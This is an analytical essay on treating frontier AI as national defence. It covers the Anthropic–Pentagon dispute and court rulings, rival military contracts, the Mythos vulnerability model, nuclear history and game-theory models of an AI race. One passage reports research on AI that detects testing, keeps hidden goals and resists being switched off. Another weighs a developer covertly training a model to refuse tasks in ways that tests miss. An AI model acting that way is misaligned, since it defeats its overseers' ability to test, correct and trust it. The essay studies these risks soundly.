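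The second objection concerns who decides how much danger is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped to develop the analysis of nuclear risks during the Cold War. He proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He named a limit that the public could debate, despite the arms race with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and safety groups now cite a race with China, and speculative threats to human existence, to justify setting the limits themselves.

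This argument is a good reply to Hegseth's memorandum, which specifies no acceptable failure rate. The paper's account of military AI is less convincing now. It describes a lack of "definable success", which is hard to maintain after the army's experience with Maven. It also treats AI developers as too willing to lower standards for military use, but in the largest dispute since then, a developer told the Pentagon that its own product was not reliable enough.

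### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon had previously treated Anthropic as trustworthy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the company received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The rules for military use of Claude were looser than the public ones and by January 2026 allowed offensive hacking. But they had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

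In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet reliably control weapons on its own, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. The two restrictions offered less protection than they seemed to, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

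Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, objected to a supplier limiting lawful operations. He said Anthropic told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. His complaint about that procedure was fair, because officers can't sensibly wait for a supplier's permission during an attack, but it did not address Amodei's doubts about whether the weapons would work.

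Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to drop the restrictions. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and essential to it. Amodei replied that he could not "in good conscience" agree.

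On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them up to six months to comply. Hegseth demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose "in defense of the Republic" and barred military contractors from doing business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

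### One designation, two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The courts have since reached opposite conclusions.

| | Northern California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| **Law at issue** | A military procurement law based on a 2010 act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **First ruling** | 26 March: designation and Trump's order blocked | 8 April: request to suspend the designation refused |
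| **Main ruling** | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| **Next step** | Pentagon free to choose another supplier lawfully | 13 October: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

When a court first blocked the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), the Pentagon's technology chief said the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. A ruling in August made the block permanent, MeriTalk reports.

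The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had justified the label in a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found undisputed evidence that the company could not reach, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The military also tests each new version before using it. Government lawyers then relied mainly on a loss of trust, citing the company's criticism of the Pentagon in the press. Lin ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for that criticism.

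In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This is the government's best argument. A company that can't change a model after delivery still trains the next one, and could teach it to refuse certain tasks in a way that military tests might miss. But any developer could do this, and Anthropic differed from its competitors mainly in having openly refused. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other such models.

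The government's supporters also repeat Michael's argument that no private company should set the military's rules. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, an institute lawyer accepts that a company may decline the Pentagon's business but objects to "a private veto over lawful operations". The objection fits this case poorly, because Anthropic offered to help the military move to another supplier.

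By 10 September 2026, the military had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow. The designation remains in force under one law but is void under the other. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the Washington case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it.

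Anthropic's warnings received little attention inside the Pentagon, where officials insisted that defence required unrestricted access. The attempt to punish the company drew far more attention to the warnings elsewhere.

### What the rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement to work on classified networks a few hours after Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told officials not to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because this would harm their relations with the technology industry. The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted use for "any lawful purpose" but said it could install technical guardrails. Altman said the agreement also reflected OpenAI's ban on domestic mass surveillance and its requirement of "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's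 *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to strengthen the wording on surveillance (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

The Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that, at least in public statements, resembled the ones it had rejected from Anthropic. The important difference may be who interprets them. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) argues that OpenAI's contract permits whatever the government considers legal. OpenAI maintains that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

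Sam Biddle of The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) shows that in July 2025 the four companies promised not only software but also to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, receive briefings on military missions and forecast the dangers of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote *Safety Co-Option*, told The Intercept that this forecasting was a conflict of interest. The Pentagon has good reason to ask the companies because they know their models best, but it also needs independent checks for the same reason.

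OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February allows the company's engineers to work alongside military commands. Officials blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. The Google and xAI documents that The Intercept received have no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

Another document in the release described OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then said it was not the final version. OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that officials removed it. The Intercept found that the matching passage in the later contract is blacked out, so outsiders cannot check what replaced it. Lowering refusal rates can serve a legitimate purpose. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from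 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous germs. But lowering refusal rates could also remove a safeguard against an unlawful order.

By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

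### Mythos and EternalBlue

The government's need for AI in cyber defence soon complicated its ban on Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software.

Finding a flaw helps both defenders and attackers. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name but never checks the name's length. A model that reads the code can detect the missing check and write a longer name that spills into the neighbouring memory. If the program crashes, the crash confirms the flaw. The program's maintainer can use this proof to write and test a repair, and an attacker can use it as a first step towards taking over the machine. The repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack computers whose owners have not updated them.

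Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by not releasing Mythos to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access for defensive work to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also briefed American officials and gave some agencies access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the NSA and NASA began using Mythos around April, although Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June other agencies were still asking for Mythos while the White House gave them no clear guidance.

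American agencies have reportedly used Mythos to patch their own systems and tested it against foreign networks. Testing it against foreign networks would not necessarily break Anthropic's rules, since its rules for the military already allowed offensive hacking. "Defensive" fairly describes Project Glasswing, but not everything a spy agency might do with the same model.

The NSA has lost control of a hacking tool before. EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Windows, and the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. After learning that someone had stolen the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. In May the WannaCry attack used it to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.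 The United States blamed North Korea. In June Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in the NotPetya attack, which caused $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate.

EternalBlue is a strong precedent for the danger of collecting flaws in secret, but a weaker one for Project Glasswing, whose purpose is to get flaws repaired. If thieves copied Mythos itself, however, the harm could last longer, because Microsoft's patch fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue, while a stolen model could keep finding new ones. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore have good reason to treat protecting advanced models as a national security matter. Both 2017 attacks came after Microsoft had issued its patch, so finding flaws faster will help only if people also install patches faster.

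### Early access, export controls and the Accord

The US government has also cited national security to control the release of new models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order said it did not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls this a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because companies that saw Anthropic lose its best models for almost three weeks are unlikely to treat an official request as optional.

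Officials have a reason to act before a release, since they cannot recall a dangerous model that people have already copied. But in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published rules, outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had displeased them. Military contracts have also become harder to track. Poulson, who writes a newsletter on military technology, reports that the government has been phasing out anonymous access to the database that was the main public record of military AI contracts.

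Security concerns have also led to safety testing that companies might not have accepted for other reasons. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute test their models before release. The Trump administration kept the institute under a new name, and its 2025 AI Action Plan called for tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration had worked with Anthropic to prevent Claude from revealing dangerous nuclear information. After Trump's order in February 2026, the agency sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

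On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Outside auditors could provide the independent checks that the Pentagon's contracts seem to lack, but the companies' promises are voluntary.

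### The warnings so far

Most of the warnings about presenting frontier AI as national defence are less than two years old, and much of the evidence that would show whether they are right is secret.

| Warning | Date | Verdict by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a bid for AI dominance will provoke sabotage by rivals | 2025 | Untested: no state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project for this reason |
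| Abiri: racing without rules will leave every country more vulnerable | 2025 | Untested: governments have removed some rules and added others |
| Khlaaf and Myers West: talk of an arms race will lower safety standards for military AI and cause deadly failures | 2025 | Partly borne out: Hegseth ordered speed ahead of alignment, but nobody has tied a deadly failure to that order |
| Amodei: AI will allow mass surveillance of Americans that the law did not anticipate | December 2025 to February 2026 | Untested: no public evidence that the military has used frontier AI this way |
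| Amodei: Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons | December 2025 to February 2026 | Untested: Anthropic's contracts forbade the use |
| Altman: the label on Anthropic will damage the Pentagon's relations with technology companies | February 2026 | Untested: seven companies signed by May, but others may have stayed away quietly |
| Michael: Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation | March 2026 | Not borne out: the company cannot reach or change delivered models, and the government has backed away from the claim |
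| Anthropic: the Washington ruling exposes other companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*) | October 2026 | Untested: no other company is known to have received the label for refusing |

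## Whether the earlier cases are a guide to frontier AI

People know about germ-weapon research, phone surveillance, drone strikes and spyware largely because something went wrong, so these cases are a biased sample. Suppose governments present 20 technologies as defensive and someone abuses eight of them. The rate of abuse is 40%, but a writer who works from a list of scandals will find only those eight and conclude that abuse always follows.

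Secrecy biases the count in the other direction. If officials abused another three of the 20 and nobody found out, the true rate would be 11 in 20, or 55%, rather than 40%. Neither figure alone would show that the defensive frame did harm, because that requires a comparison with similar technologies that nobody had called defensive. If people abused 40% of those as well, the frame probably made no difference.

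The earlier cases are not a basis for estimating odds for frontier AI, but they are more useful as evidence of how safeguards fail. Government lawyers once interpreted the word "relevant" broadly enough to cover almost every American's phone records, and they could interpret a contract that permits "any lawful purpose" in a similar way.

### Defensive programmes that turned out better

Spy satellites are probably the best counter-example, because they made both the United States and the Soviet Union safer even though they had military uses. The United States first recovered film from one in August 1960. Soviet writers warned that the pictures would help the Americans prepare an attack, and in 1962 Soviet diplomats asked the United Nations to condemn satellite spying. The warning was partly right, since the pictures helped American planners choose targets. But they also showed that the Soviet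 Union had far fewer long-range missiles than American officials had feared. The Soviet Union launched its own spy satellites and dropped its objection in 1963. In 1972 the two countries promised not to interfere with the satellites that each used to check the other's compliance with arms treaties.

Vaccine stockpiles have an even better record. After 2001 the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. No government has publicly treated the purchase as preparation for an attack, so George Wald's fear that vaccines could alarm a rival did not come true in this case.

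Missile defence is a less reassuring case. On 10 September 2001 Senator Joe Biden warned that abandoning the 1972 treaty that limited such defences could start a new arms race. President Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty the following year. In 2012 Biden's warning would have looked like a false alarm, because the United States and Russia had twice agreed to cut their arsenals and the United States had installed only a few dozen long-range interceptors. But the warning was partly borne out in 2018, 16 years after the withdrawal, when President Putin unveiled weapons designed to get past American defences and blamed the American decision to leave the treaty.

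The rival that the satellites watched soon had satellites of its own, and a vaccine can't be used to attack an enemy. Frontier AI shares the first advantage, since China is also building it, but unlike a vaccine, it can be used in an attack.

### The Manhattan Project

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, but it began as a defence against a German bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that an atomic bomb was possible and that Germany might be working on one. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission a few months earlier.

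In November 1944 an American intelligence team led by the physicist Samuel Goudsmit read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left that December after hearing that the Germans had given up, and he seems to have been the only scientist who resigned for that reason. In a 1985 essay he recalled that many of those who stayed wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He wrote that most were content to let somebody else decide how to use it. This is one man's memory after 40 years, and few of his colleagues had heard what Goudsmit found.

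Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory did object to the way officials planned to use the bomb. In their report of 11 June 1945, named after their chairman, James Franck, they warned that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years. They also warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island.

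Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Five days later four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". There is no evidence that President Truman read the Franck Report before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August, and the public could not read it until 1946.

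The warning that the monopoly would not last proved correct when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The arms race also came, but it is harder to attribute to the surprise attack, since Stalin had begun his own programme during the war and had spies at Los Alamos. Secrecy limited the report's reach. By the time it was written, the German threat that had justified the project was gone, and officials were instead justifying the bomb as a way to finish the war with Japan.

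*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some cover scientists' early attempts to control nuclear technology, and others borrow ideas from deterrence, arms treaties or the regulation of power stations. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is software that private companies develop quickly and that inspectors would struggle to detect. There has also been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima to persuade governments that they face the same danger.

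Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because it shows mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Dario Amodei has proposed that democracies should first gain military superiority through AI and then share its benefits. His proposal would probably meet the same objection.

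The review has its own selection problem because Hatz included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Work by scholars who thought the comparison worthless was therefore unlikely to qualify. She acknowledges that the nuclear age happened only once, which makes it hard to separate its general lessons from chance outcomes.

### Four differences

**AI is general-purpose.** A germ laboratory has a narrow range of uses, but one AI model can write software, summarise a general's email and look for ways into a foreign network. Swedish legislators had to pass new laws before the police could use surveillance powers for new purposes, whereas an AI user may need only to type a different request. The record of function creep in earlier technologies therefore applies even more strongly to AI.

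The record of arms control applies less well. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for treaties. Military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres and so would stand out. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or to do it with far fewer chips.

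Private companies build frontier AI, which makes spyware a better guide than the Manhattan Project. Commercial interests gave NSO a reason to believe its customers, and they give AI companies reasons to hurry. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. He adds that companies used to hold back some finished models for many months, whereas outside testers now typically get a few days to a few weeks. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change.

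Private development also makes warnings harder to silence. Google's employees could publish their letter about Project Maven within weeks, which Franck's committee could not legally do. This advantage shrinks as companies move work onto classified networks.

**The public already uses frontier AI.** Ordinary users can discover that a model makes things up, whereas the public had no way to inspect the NSA's phone database. Companies that needed secure products helped to defeat the Clipper chip and the export limits on encryption, and AI's customers may resist bad restrictions in the same way. But dependence on AI makes good restrictions harder to impose. Congress could close Total Information Awareness partly because no agency relied on it yet. A government that decided to withdraw an AI model would have to consider every hospital, bank and army unit that used it. Late warnings are therefore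 likely to have even less effect than in the earlier cases, and false alarms would do more harm.

**Frontier AI might act against its users' intent.** A drone does not choose targets unless somebody builds it to, and Pegasus has no aims. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why advanced AI could be different. Developers train models by rewarding behaviour they want, but many goals can produce the same behaviour, and a model may act differently after training. Current models can often detect when someone is testing them. A system can also achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so a superintelligent system could harm people without being hostile to them.

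Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, since by hypothesis people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to imagine too, and that being hard to imagine does not make a threat improbable.

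The earlier cases mostly involve people misusing tools that worked, so they offer little guidance on the danger that an AI system may not obey its operators. The closest precedent is a germ escaping from a laboratory, which also spreads without anyone's permission, but a germ does not look for gaps in the laboratory's procedures as an AI system might. If anything, the earlier cases make the defensive case for AI look too strong, because a system that may not obey its operators is poor protection for them.

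### If the rival does not hold back

Supporters of a fast American programme reply that holding back is worse than racing if China does not hold back too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the problem as a game between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One country builds AGI first and receives a benefit *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates,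 both face an expected harm *c* from accidents, misuse and war.

A country that accelerates while its rival holds back gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) on average, but also incurs a shared loss, *c*. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the country benefits overall if *c* is below 2 and is worse off if *c* is above 2.

| Shared cost *c* | Both hold back | One accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
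|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 each | 7 for the racer, 3 for the rival | 5 each |
| 3 | 6 each | 5 for the racer, 1 for the rival | 3 each |

When the cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. When the cost is 3, a country that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too, because it gets 6 instead of 5. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they trust one another to stay at their posts.

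In both rows, a country whose rival accelerates does better by accelerating too. The American Enterprise Institute's reply is therefore correct about one-sided restraint, at least in this model, but that doesn't mean an agreement would fail.

Some papers reach a prisoner's dilemma by leaving out of the payoffs the risk of a disaster that hurts both sides. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone must lose by that measure, because the measure doesn't count shared disasters. The paper leaves them out on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while loss of control lies in the future. That may be how governments think, but it doesn't show that they are right.

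*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates how likely catastrophe must be before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance is enough, because a country that builds alone then has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 9, so the expected gain and loss cancel out. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. A commenter objected that leaders might value winning far more because they hope superintelligence would greatly extend their own lives.

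*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe play earns more points in every round. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each if they avoid a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Once the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%, both would do better on average by playing safe. In the experiment, falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe play, which suggests that a country losing the AI race may be more dangerous than the one leading it.

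Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that speed could reduce the danger. She thinks states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, and that a faster and more open race would shorten that period. Her argument depends on openness as well as speed, but competitors have an obvious reason to move fast without being open.

Racing to develop AI is hardly worth the risk if the winner gains little over the loser. Fearon argues that even a large lead in AI would not let a country safely attack a nuclear power, because the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect them from computer networks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that losing the race is much less frightening if AI does not give the winner a decisive advantage.

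The one real test of unilateral restraint came in 1969, when Nixon gave up germ weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, which then secretly built the Biopreparat weapons program. The United States suffered no military defeat as a result, because its nuclear weapons still protected it. If superintelligence could disable those weapons, unilateral restraint on AI would be far more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman point out that the same assumption also weakens the case for racing, because a rival that feared losing its nuclear deterrent would have the motive for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

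In the stag hunt with the payoffs above, a country does better by holding back if the chance that its rival is also holding back is greater than 2/*c*, where *c* is the shared cost. When the shared cost is 3, a country needs to be about 67% sure of its rival, and when it is 6, about 33%. Inspections therefore do not have to be perfect, and the higher the shared cost, the less reliable they need to be. If the cost is below 2, however, even certainty is not enough, and an agreement would need penalties as well as inspectors.

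Katzke and Futerman give an example of how doubt about a rival leads to a race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that inspections reveal a breach but do not prevent one. A state that believed it could gain a decisive advantage might still break the agreement and gamble on winning the race.

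When Abraham and colleagues repeat their game over many rounds, cooperation is easier to sustain if steady development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. If being first brings a large advantage, an agreement therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI becomes more likely to arrive soon.

Roussel and colleagues go further and find conditions in which a country should pause even if its rival races. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing country wins. For two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, a mutual pause is stable under their formulas once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. At about 8.9 times, pausing is the better choice even if the rival races. If the loser keeps some of the benefit, so that the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

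A country that "pauses" in this model still has an 18% chance of safely building superintelligence first, so pausing is closer to careful development than to a real halt. The papers against racing are not fully independent, because Dung co-wrote three of them and two of Roussel's co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

A payoff table cannot establish what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues think it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The American Enterprise Institute points instead to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced in 2025 a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Outsiders could easily confuse a company's plan with a government's crash programme. During the Manhattan Project, Goudsmit could not check what Germany was doing until eight months before the Americans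 tested their bomb.
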